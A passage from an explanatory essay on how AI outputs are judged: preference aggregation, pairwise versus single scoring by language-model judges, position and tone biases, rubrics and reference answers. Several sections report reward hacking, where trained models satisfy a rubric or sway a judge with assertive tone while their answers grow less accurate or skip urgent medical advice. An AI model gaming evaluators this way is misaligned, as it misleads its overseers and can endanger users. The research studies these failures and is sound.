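This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose 20 percent of people value a special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 80 percent value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority chooses the special option 99 percent of the time and the majority chooses it 38 percent of the time, for an average of 50 percent. Every pair of options then splits evenly, so nobody can identify the special option from the verdicts, even though its average value is 0.2 and that of each other option is 0.08.

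The usual method, which fits one reward model to everyone's verdicts and trains the system to score highly, can do worse than this limit. If training can change the system freely, the method's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when β is 5. For large β it can be about β, twice the unavoidable loss. But developers normally keep a system close to the one they started with, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an option the system almost never produces, because the reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rarer ones between options the system does produce. For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, the distortion has no upper limit.

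The same problem affects Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. Its leaderboard fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, so Gölz and colleagues' bounds apply, and the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one ranked lower. The bounds describe the worst possible group of users, and nobody yet knows how far real leaderboards fall short.

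### Choosing answers without scores

Some researchers have responded by dropping scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a model to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. Developers then look for a *policy*, a set of probabilities for giving each possible answer, that wins at least half the time against every other policy. If two players both use this policy, neither can do better by switching alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Such a policy always exists, even when the preferences contain cycles.

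In Condorcet's example, the Nash policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. A system that always gave A would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always gave C, but the mixture wins exactly half the time against any rival. If the cycle is uneven, the probabilities change. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent, and C beats A 60 percent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would put A first because of its large margin over B. The Nash policy gives C two-thirds of the time, and A and B a sixth each. A rival that always gave A would win half the time against this policy, because its advantage against B would offset its disadvantage against C.

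In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting system. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which extends this approach to games that account for risk, notes that the game has exactly one solution with this penalty.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable limit, even when developers keep the system close to its starting point. With β = 5, Nash learning achieves at least 39 percent of the best possible average value. This is a better guarantee than the usual method offers, but Nash learning still doesn't recover how strong people's preferences are. In the ibuprofen example, A wins 62 percent of the time, so a Nash policy without a penalty would always give A and never warn the people who take blood thinners.

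Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it can give several answers. But they prove that it mixes answers only if no answer beats all the others, so an answer that beats every rival with 51 percent of the vote becomes the only one the system gives. Mixing can also be harmful when a cycle comes from a judge's mistakes. For example, a system should not rotate among three answers if only one of them states the correct dose.

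Without scores, a developer cannot directly set a pass mark or pool answers to different questions, because a preference model predicts only whether one answer would probably beat another and assigns no value to an answer by itself. Given only the four dangerous replies about sildenafil, a Nash policy would still send the best of them.

### Whether an ideal would remove the cycles

Another remedy is to describe an ideal answer and score each output by how far it falls short. These scores are numbers, so ranking by them cannot produce a cycle. Suppose a judge marks the three answers out of 3 for accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the marks on each criterion rank the answers in the same order as before.

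| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ideal answer would score 3 on every criterion. If all criteria count equally, each answer falls short by 3 marks, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. If accuracy counts double, A falls short by 3, B by 4 and C by 5, so the ranking is A, B, C. If clarity counts double, the ranking is B, C, A.

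The ideal is the same in every case, so the weights must determine the ranking. Even without the ideal, adding up the marks with accuracy counted double gives the same order, with A at 9, B at 8 and C at 7. The cycle disappears because someone has decided how much clarity is worth relative to accuracy and applied that decision to every pair. A judge who only counts how many criteria each answer wins doesn't make that decision.

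Similarly, Feng and colleagues think that language-model judges often contradict themselves because they apply different standards to different pairs. When they asked judges to write a rubric for each question first, violations of a consistent ordering fell by 11 percent. This modest improvement suggests that a judge with written criteria may not always weigh them the same way.

A group's verdicts can still form a cycle when its members agree on an ideal. Suppose three raters accept the same ideal and the same marks, but one gives double weight to accuracy, another to clarity and the third to brevity. Their rankings could be A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, as in Condorcet's example.

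## Asking the judge about one output or two

Scoring two answers separately and picking the higher score can give a different result from comparing them directly. People and language models sometimes score answer A above answer B when they see each one alone, but choose B when they see both.

### The case for pairs

The psychologist Donald Laming held that there is no absolute judgement, and that people judge anything by comparing it with something else. Everyday speech gives him some support, since, as Biernat observes, a parent who calls a five-year-old brilliant means only that she is brighter than others, not that she is ready for an Ivy League university. If Laming is right, a teacher who marks a single essay is still comparing it with remembered ones. Marks may then drift, because the same essay can look better after ten weak ones than after ten strong ones.

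In *comparative judgement*, a method of marking schoolwork, teachers see two essays at a time and say only which is better. A model like Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's then uses their verdicts to place the essays on a scale. This makes it matter less whether a teacher is strict or generous. According to the education blog Learning Spy, people are very bad at judging the quality of one thing by itself, but find it much easier to weigh up the similarities and differences between two. Goffin and Olson, in *Is It All Relative?*, make a similar case for rating employees by comparing them with other people.

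Comparing essays in pairs takes many verdicts. Thirty essays make 435 pairs, and teachers have to make 150 comparisons even if each essay appears in only ten. The resulting ranking contains no advice for pupils and doesn't show who should pass. Agreement between teachers doesn't prove that the ranking is right either, since two groups that both favoured neat handwriting could produce nearly identical rankings.

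Laming's claim also seems too strong for some criteria. An examiner checking whether an essay has exactly three paragraphs can count them without thinking of any other essay.

### When preferences reverse

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, and all of them said what salary they would pay. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average offers.

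| | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but most had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw that the other candidate had written 10. They therefore gave more weight to experience when they saw both candidates.

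Hsee and his colleagues also explain what people need to know to judge one thing by itself. Suppose one business school applicant has a test score of 610 and another has 590. Someone who knows only that higher is better can't say whether either score is good. Someone who knows that the average is 600 will call 610 good and 590 bad, but if the average is 500, both will seem good. Knowing the best and worst scores helps people make finer judgments. The gap between 590 and 610 looks larger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

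Scoring one output therefore requires knowledge that comparing two does not. That knowledge doesn't have to include an ideal, because the top of the range can be the best score that applicants usually get.

A reversal doesn't show which verdict is right. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so the comparison corrected a mistake. But comparing can also give weight to a difference that won't matter later. A shopper may pay extra for a television because its picture is slightly sharper than the one beside it, and never notice the sharpness at home. Most chatbot users see only one answer, so they may not notice such differences either.

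### When the worse answer sounds more confident

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant differences affect language-model judges. They prepared 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check. For one prompt, the answer had to summarize how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, include certain keywords and use bullet points in one paragraph. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, then produced versions that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering. These versions still followed the rules, so each deserved a tie with the original.

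The judges were two small and two large models from the Llama and Qwen families. They were instructed to consider only the formatting rules and could declare a tie. When they scored each answer alone from 1 to 7, they gave both versions the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time and tended to favour the restyled version.

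A further experiment used open-ended questions. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had another model restyle the losing answer without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes, and asked the judge again.

| Change to the losing answer | Pairwise verdicts that flipped | Verdicts from single scores that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
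| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The large judges were about as easy to sway as the small ones. Some of these flips may have been reasonable, because open-ended questions have no agreed best answer and a more confident tone could be an improvement. The formatting prompts allow a stricter test. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke some of them, and made the rule-breaking answer more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the rule-breaking answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of single scores hardly changed.

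A system trained to score well with such a judge could gain a lot by changing its tone. Suppose it wins 40 percent of its comparisons, and an assertive tone turns 35 percent of its losses into wins. Its win rate rises to 61 percent, although none of its answers is more accurate. If the tone reversed only 9 percent of its losses, the win rate would be about 45 percent. Tripathi and colleagues didn't train a system this way, but they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking, while the ranking based on single scores changed less.

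### Ordinary pairs and deceptive pairs

Pairwise comparison does better when neither answer is deceptive. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 1,131 human verdicts about ordinary answers and 319 pairs in which one answer looks better but fails to follow the instruction. In one such pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth, although the user had asked for one example.

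| Judge | Deceptive pairs, single scores | Deceptive pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Language-model judges tend to favor long answers and an authoritative tone, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that direct comparison makes these biases worse. But when they read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts, they found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge then chose.

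Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer separately, then look at both answers with the two analyses and pick one. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36 to 54 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 68 to 78 percent, but GPT-4o improved by less than a point. On ordinary pairs, it lowered the judges' accuracy by three points at most. Analysing the answers separately seems to matter, because GPT-3.5 reached only 38 percent when it wrote its analyses with both answers in view.

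### Why a pair magnifies small differences

Suppose two answers about warfarin give the same advice, but one sounds more confident, and the judge slightly prefers confidence. Judged alone, the answers might deserve 5.0 and 5.1 in the judge's view, and both would round to 5. Side by side, they differ only in confidence, so the confident answer wins every time. This sensitivity is useful if the extra tenth of a point comes from listing an additional warning sign. But a comparison magnifies both kinds of difference, so the judge needs a criterion for which one should count.

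Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because Jeong and colleagues used unrounded scores for most judges on the deceptive pairs and single scoring still did better. They suggest that a judge who sees two answers pays more attention to whatever is easy to compare, like an interviewer who hires the more fluent speaker for an engineering job.

Comparing pairs can therefore reveal biases that don't show up in single scores. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a 2026 study of judges that listen to speech, changing the volume of a recording did not significantly change a Gemini model's single scores, but the same model favoured louder recordings in pairwise comparisons.

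### What single scores miss

Single scores tend to bunch together. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a test in which GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers. On 7,000 pairs, its single scores tied 60 percent of the time, while its direct comparisons tied 4 percent of the time. Choosing by single scores captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, and choosing by direct comparison captured 61 percent. But in a stricter test, which used four answers per prompt and counted the cost of each method, comparing every pair did worse than single scoring.

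Developers can recover some of the lost detail without using pairs. Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the usual method of taking the most likely score with averaging all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. In their illustration, the most likely score for each of two answers is 5, but the averages are 3.84 and 3.31, which breaks the tie.

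The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 tests. On one benchmark, it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's single scores from 84 to 88 percent, close to the 90 percent the model achieved when comparing pairs. A small Llama model went from 72 to 79 percent, which was better than any pairwise method the researchers tried with it. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first often reduced accuracy, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score. The method requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

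Evidence from current models still suggests that judges are more reliable when they compare two outputs than when they score one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated how reliably one judge could rank systems given unlimited questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With six current judges, single scoring reached 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the question set. Pairwise comparison reached 0.99, but that estimate is based on only 11 systems.

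Adding questions can't raise these limits, because the limits depend on how much judges disagree about particular systems. For the same reason, a bias shared by every judge doesn't lower them. If all judges liked confident answers, they would agree with one another, and their rankings would look reliable. Anand's results are therefore compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues.

### Averages and win counts

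Developers face the same choice when they rank whole systems over many questions. They can average each system's scores, or count how often its output beats another system's. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared the two methods in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, using tasks with known answers. The output closer to the correct answer won each comparison.

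Win counts can favour a weak system. Nine programs estimated the probability that a comment was toxic, and one of them, XGBoost, gave only 0 or 1. It was the least accurate, at 75 percent, but came first in the Bradley-Terry ranking. If a comment was toxic, XGBoost's 1 beat another program's 0.95, even though both programs were right. When XGBoost was wrong, its error was as large as possible, but it still counted as only one loss.

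Averages have the opposite weakness, because a few very bad outputs can outweigh many good ones. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5 percent of the outputs of six text-rewriting systems. The altered version of one system, MICE, had a worse average error than any of the six unaltered systems, but the pairwise ranking still put it ahead of three of them. Levtsov and Ustalov say that averages underestimate strong systems that make rare but serious errors. That may be true when the errors are garbled paragraphs, but if five answers in a hundred recommend a fatal dose, those five matter more than the 95 good ones.

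They recommend pairwise comparison when quality is hard to define, as it is for much writing, and average scores when there is a clear measure. Pairwise rankings need many more comparisons if ties are common.

### The order of the answers

A judge's choice can depend on which answer it reads first. When Zarei and colleagues made judges pick a winner between two answers, reversing their order changed 24 percent of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1's. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, found an average error of 31 percent across eight judges when the order was reversed.

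Judges differ in which position they favor. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That exceeds the typical improvement of 7 points in the published win rates Anand collected, yet only about 16 percent of the papers he checked controlled for order. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on summaries changed with the order, and in 794 of those cases it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts on the same summaries.

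A judge's average lean toward the first or second answer can hide how often the order of the answers changes its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 percent, which ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 15 and whichever comes second in another 15. The two leans cancel out, so this measure gives zero even though 30 verdicts depend on the order.

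The effect is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as Brocai and Becker found with school texts. The judge's choice of a winner may then mean little. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored two sets of answers one answer at a time, and the scores differed by only 0.19 points out of ten on average. When asked to compare the answers, it still picked winners, but it often changed its choice when asked again.

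Scoring one output at a time avoids any effect from which answer comes first, but the order of the score options can still influence the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found this effect in six judges.

### Choosing a format and running both orders

Scoring one output at a time suits rules that an output either follows or breaks, and it is safer when the system being judged can learn what the judge rewards. Pairwise comparison is better for choosing between similar outputs when quality is hard to define, as long as nobody needs to know whether the winner is good enough. For important choices, a developer can have the judge analyse each output separately before comparing them, and ask a person to check cases where the scores and the comparison disagree.

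Anyone who uses pairs should run both orders:

1. Ask about each pair twice, in separate conversations, with the answers in opposite positions. Allow ties.
2. If the same answer wins both times, count a win. If the winner changes, count half a win for each answer.
3. Report how often the winner changed, as well as the final win rate.

Some evaluations also have the judge rate how large the difference is. *Before the Action* (2026) gives an answer 1 point if it is judged much better, 0.75 if better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 if worse, and 0 if much worse. It then averages the scores from the two presentation orders. If the judge rates A much better in one order but worse in the other, A's average is 0.625. That looks like a modest win, so the benchmark also records whether the two verdicts agreed.

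Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and it doesn't correct a preference for style, because a confident answer sounds confident in either position. Tripathi and colleagues ran both orders, and restyling the losing answer still flipped about 35 percent of the pairwise verdicts. Developers can test their own judge the same way, by making losing answers sound more confident without changing the content and counting how many now win.

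## Writing the standard down: rubrics, reference answers and distance from an ideal

A confident tone can sway a judge who compares two answers, and a judge who scores answers one at a time may give most of them the same score. Developers try to prevent these problems by writing down what the judge should look for. They can list criteria in a rubric, supply a reference answer, or describe the best possible answer and measure how far each output is from it. Each option requires them to specify more about what a good answer is than the one before.

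### How a rubric becomes a score

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that different judges can check separately with the same results. In the most detailed rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sort criteria into four kinds and give each kind a weight: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall (0.9). A pitfall is a mistake, and an answer earns the weight by avoiding it. The score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A rubric for the question about ibuprofen and warfarin might look like this:

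| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination is unsafe (Essential) | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Explains the risk of bleeding (Important) | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sends the patient to a doctor or pharmacist (Important) | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lists the signs of a bleed (Optional) | 0.3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Avoids false reassurance (Pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
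| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.92** | **0.53** | **0.44** |

The scores put the answers in the same order as the judge did. A similar rubric for the question about sildenafil would give all four answers almost nothing, because all of them call a dangerous combination safe. So a rubric can separate the two batches, which no number of pairwise verdicts within each batch could do. (Someone still has to decide what score is good enough.)

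Answer E, which adds a question about the patient's dose, would score 1.00 just as answer A does, although the judge preferred E. Full marks therefore don't make A ideal. Chen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of rubrics, which separate poor answers from acceptable ones well but often can't separate good answers from excellent ones.

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. The best models doubled their average score within a year, but their performance still dropped by a third in the worst cases.

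### Rubrics compared with other evaluators

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, usually after reading a reference answer. A judge then scored the small model's responses, and training made higher-scoring responses more likely. In one experiment, the researchers varied what the judge was given and tested the resulting models on a thousand held-out HealthBench conversations.

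| What the judge used | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No written standard | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In each case the judge gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, so only the written standard changed. Rubrics written for the specific question worked better than a fixed list of criteria such as "the response is concise". The weights mattered less, since removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional didn't lower the score. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour a model that learned from them, but the rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7 percent.

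None of those judges was a pairwise reward model, but *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with reward models. The experimenters had a model answer many user requests twice each, let different evaluators choose the better answer, and trained the model on the choices. One evaluator was a language model that scored each answer on a checklist specific to the request. Another was the same language model without a checklist, and two more were the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM. IFEval and InFoBench both test how well a model follows instructions.

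| Evaluator that chose the answers | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Language model without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Language model with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Adding the checklist turned a judge that made the model worse into one that improved it. But the paper's title is too strong, because training with Skywork beat training with checklists by a large margin on AlpacaEval, a test with more general requests. The checklist evaluator could also run small programs to check requirements such as "contains the letter R at least three times", which probably helped on IFEval, where many instructions are like this.

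A written standard can also be much shorter than a checklist. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to rank answers by whatever principle it is given in plain language. They point out that a customer service chatbot may need to be brief while a research assistant should be thorough, so the same two answers can deserve opposite rankings. When they removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy on their own benchmark fell from 81.9 to 67.4 percent. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the correct ranking depends on the principle and the model no longer had it.

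Their result on RM-Bench is more informative. The benchmark's hard questions pair a correct but plain answer with a wrong one that is detailed and well formatted. Yu and colleagues told their model to put accuracy before style and length, and it chose correctly 84.4 percent of the time. A Skywork reward model received the same principle but scored 52.6 percent, close to chance. The instruction didn't change the standard of quality it had learned in training.

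### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Human experts have had less success with rubrics. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was told to make them excellent, good or intermediate. On some tasks a lawyer scored three answers with a rubric legal experts had prepared, and on others the lawyer compared three answers in pairs.

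The lawyers' pairwise verdicts favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. Their rubric scores did so 54.2 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Scoring an answer with the rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, and comparing two answers took 1.9 minutes. When Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' judgements on each task, the pairwise ranking had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, and the rubric ranking only 0.150.

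Length explains much of this. Better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about two-thirds of the pairwise method's advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole experiment, the remainder would give a success rate of about 56 percent, close to the rubric's 54 percent. But lawyers may have been right to prefer longer answers, since covering unusual cases takes space, and the rubric scores may have depended on length too.

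The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences between the answers. When two answers were compared on a single criterion, they earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, objects that the instructions to Claude raised or lowered every aspect of quality together. Real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to catch those differences. The review also cites a test on US law exams in which a pairwise judge with a rubric did as well as ordinary rubric grading. So developers can both compare answers and write criteria down.

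The criteria can even come from comparisons. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a preferred and a rejected answer and has it write rules and principles that separate them. A reward model that used such rubrics beat others of its size by 8.4 percent. *C2* (2026) also learns rubrics from simple preferences. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy it reached when using rubrics from a model four times larger.

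A bad rubric can be worse than none. In one test that Chen and colleagues describe, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better answer from 55.6 to 42.9 percent. In another, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy on difficult pairs by an average of 27 percent. The model-written rubrics tended to emphasize format and length and miss unstated requirements, such as a plan's feasibility or safety.

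### Satisfying the rubric without improving

Flaws in a rubric matter more in training than in testing, because the system learns to do whatever earns points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions and asked three leading models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

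Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9 percent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A doctor can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead someone. This imbalance is consistent with the decline, because the trained model improved only on criteria that rewarded containing something, but the experiment doesn't prove that the imbalance caused it.

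A weak judge makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o mini did the scoring, the share of newly earned points that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Often the judge gave credit for a two-part criterion when the output met only one part. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. But even a perfect judge cannot penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

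No fixed list of criteria will cover every task. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that for any finite set of criteria, there is some notion of quality that the resulting scores don't predict at all. The theorem doesn't show that anyone holds that notion, but it is still a reason to write new criteria for different kinds of request, as most of these experiments did.

### Reference answers

Someone who writes a reference answer doesn't have to say which features matter. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and decides whether the tested answer is correct according to the reference.

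Reference answers work best when a question has one right answer. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) tested a judge called Themis with and without references. On one benchmark, references improved its results by an average of 0.090 on closed questions but only 0.007 on open-ended ones. On another benchmark, they sometimes made its results worse, because good answers can differ widely in content.

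Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that references can make judges clearly worse. They asked judges to find errors in summaries of news articles. Without the article, judges did no better with a correct reference summary than with only the summary under test. With the article, they reported far fewer nonexistent errors, but adding the reference summary undid 82 percent of that improvement in precision. Two accurate summaries of an article can include different facts, so the judges may have treated true statements as errors because the reference didn't include them.

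Even a factual question can have more right answers than its reference lists. If two people wrote a song and the reference names one of them, a strict judge will reject the other. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked 624 answers that a judge had graded using only the references. The judge had wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong. When judges were given facts from a search, their average scores for correct answers missing from the references rose from about 0.3 to between 0.65 and 0.78.

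Some researchers are more optimistic about using references for open-ended questions. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that strong references raised the average accuracy of 11 judges from 72.3 to 79.1 percent across five datasets. Two earlier ways of using references reached only 74.0 and 74.8 percent, so the instructions given with the reference matter. Weaker judges gained the most. Perhaps a reference helps judges that lack knowledge of the subject, but hurts when a judge penalises every departure from the reference.

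If no reference exists, the judge can write one by answering the question first. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps the judge catch wrong answers when its own answer is right, but makes it more likely to reject correct answers when its own is wrong.

Machine translation researchers have long evaluated translations both with and without references. BLEU, a measure from 2002, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation, so an accurate translation in different words can get a low score. Some newer measures use only the original text and the translation. In the 2023 contest at WMT, the field's main evaluation conference, the best of these came close to the best measures that also used a reference. The original text already contains what a translation has to preserve, just as the news article contains what a summary has to get right.

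A reference answer doesn't show which of its features are essential. If the reference for the warfarin question lists four signs of a bleed, a judge can't tell whether an answer with three is worse. This may be why Gunjal and colleagues got better results when a model first turned the reference into a rubric.

### Why closer to the ideal may not be better

A judge with a full ideal could rank outputs by how close they come to it, but would also need a rule for measuring distance. The ideal doesn't supply one, as Estlund's example of unequal shares showed. The simplest rule is to count the features an output has in common with the ideal.

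The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 what can go wrong with measuring distance from an ideal. Their article *The General Theory of Second Best* concerns an economy that must meet several conditions together to reach its best state. They proved that if it cannot meet one of these conditions, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. Suppose a monopoly factory pollutes a river, and an ideal economy would have neither monopolies nor pollution. The monopolist keeps prices high by producing less than competing firms would, which also limits the pollution. If nobody can stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly removes one departure from the ideal, but the extra output may harm the river more than the lower prices help customers.

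The same thing can happen with medical advice. Suppose the ideal answer to a patient's question gives the right diagnosis, states it confidently and includes a dose. Two drafts both get the diagnosis wrong.

| Answer | Right diagnosis | Confident | Gives a dose | Features in common with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Draft 1 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Draft 2 | no | no | no | 0 |

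Draft 1 is closer to the ideal but much more dangerous. A patient who trusts it may take the wrong medicine, but one who reads the hedged draft is more likely to check with a doctor.

Changing the weights can't fix this. Draft 1 has two of the ideal's features and draft 2 has none, so draft 1 scores higher whatever positive weights the features have. Negative weights for confidence and doses would put draft 2 ahead, but they would also penalise a correct answer for being clear and specific. The rule has to let the value of one feature depend on another. For example, a correct diagnosis could earn 1 point, and confidence and a dose could each add 1 point if the diagnosis is correct and subtract 1 if it is wrong. The ideal then scores 3, draft 2 scores 0 and draft 1 scores -2.

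Ordinary rubrics have this problem too. An answer's rubric score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, so it measures how close the answer is to one that meets them all. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model with weighted medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on a separate set of criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians had written those criteria to check whether an answer gets the main decision right. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

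The rubrics encouraged this by letting minor points make up for a missing major one. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. An answer that lists three useful home remedies but omits the need for emergency care would get no credit for that group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels its credit whatever else the answer contains. A model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on HealthBench. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so the loss came partly from how the criteria were added up.

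After training with the grouped rubrics, the model still scored well below its original 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. Before training, its cautious answers got the main decision right more often but left out much else. The problem also depends on the task. Two judges comparing writing samples without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained with ordinary weighted rubrics. Perhaps an extra good feature in a story is less likely to make its other features harmful.

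### Finding an ideal that nobody stated

People can have an ideal they can't describe, and their comparisons may reveal it. In psychologist Clyde Coombs's *unfolding model*, items lie along a line and each person has an *ideal point* on it. The person prefers whichever item is closer to that point.

Suppose a user compares answers that differ only in length, and prefers 180 words to 100 and 100 words to 300. If the user always prefers the length closer to their ideal, the first choice puts that ideal above 140 words, the midpoint of 100 and 180, and the second puts it below 200, the midpoint of 100 and 300. A further choice between 150 and 190 words would cut this range in half, at 170.

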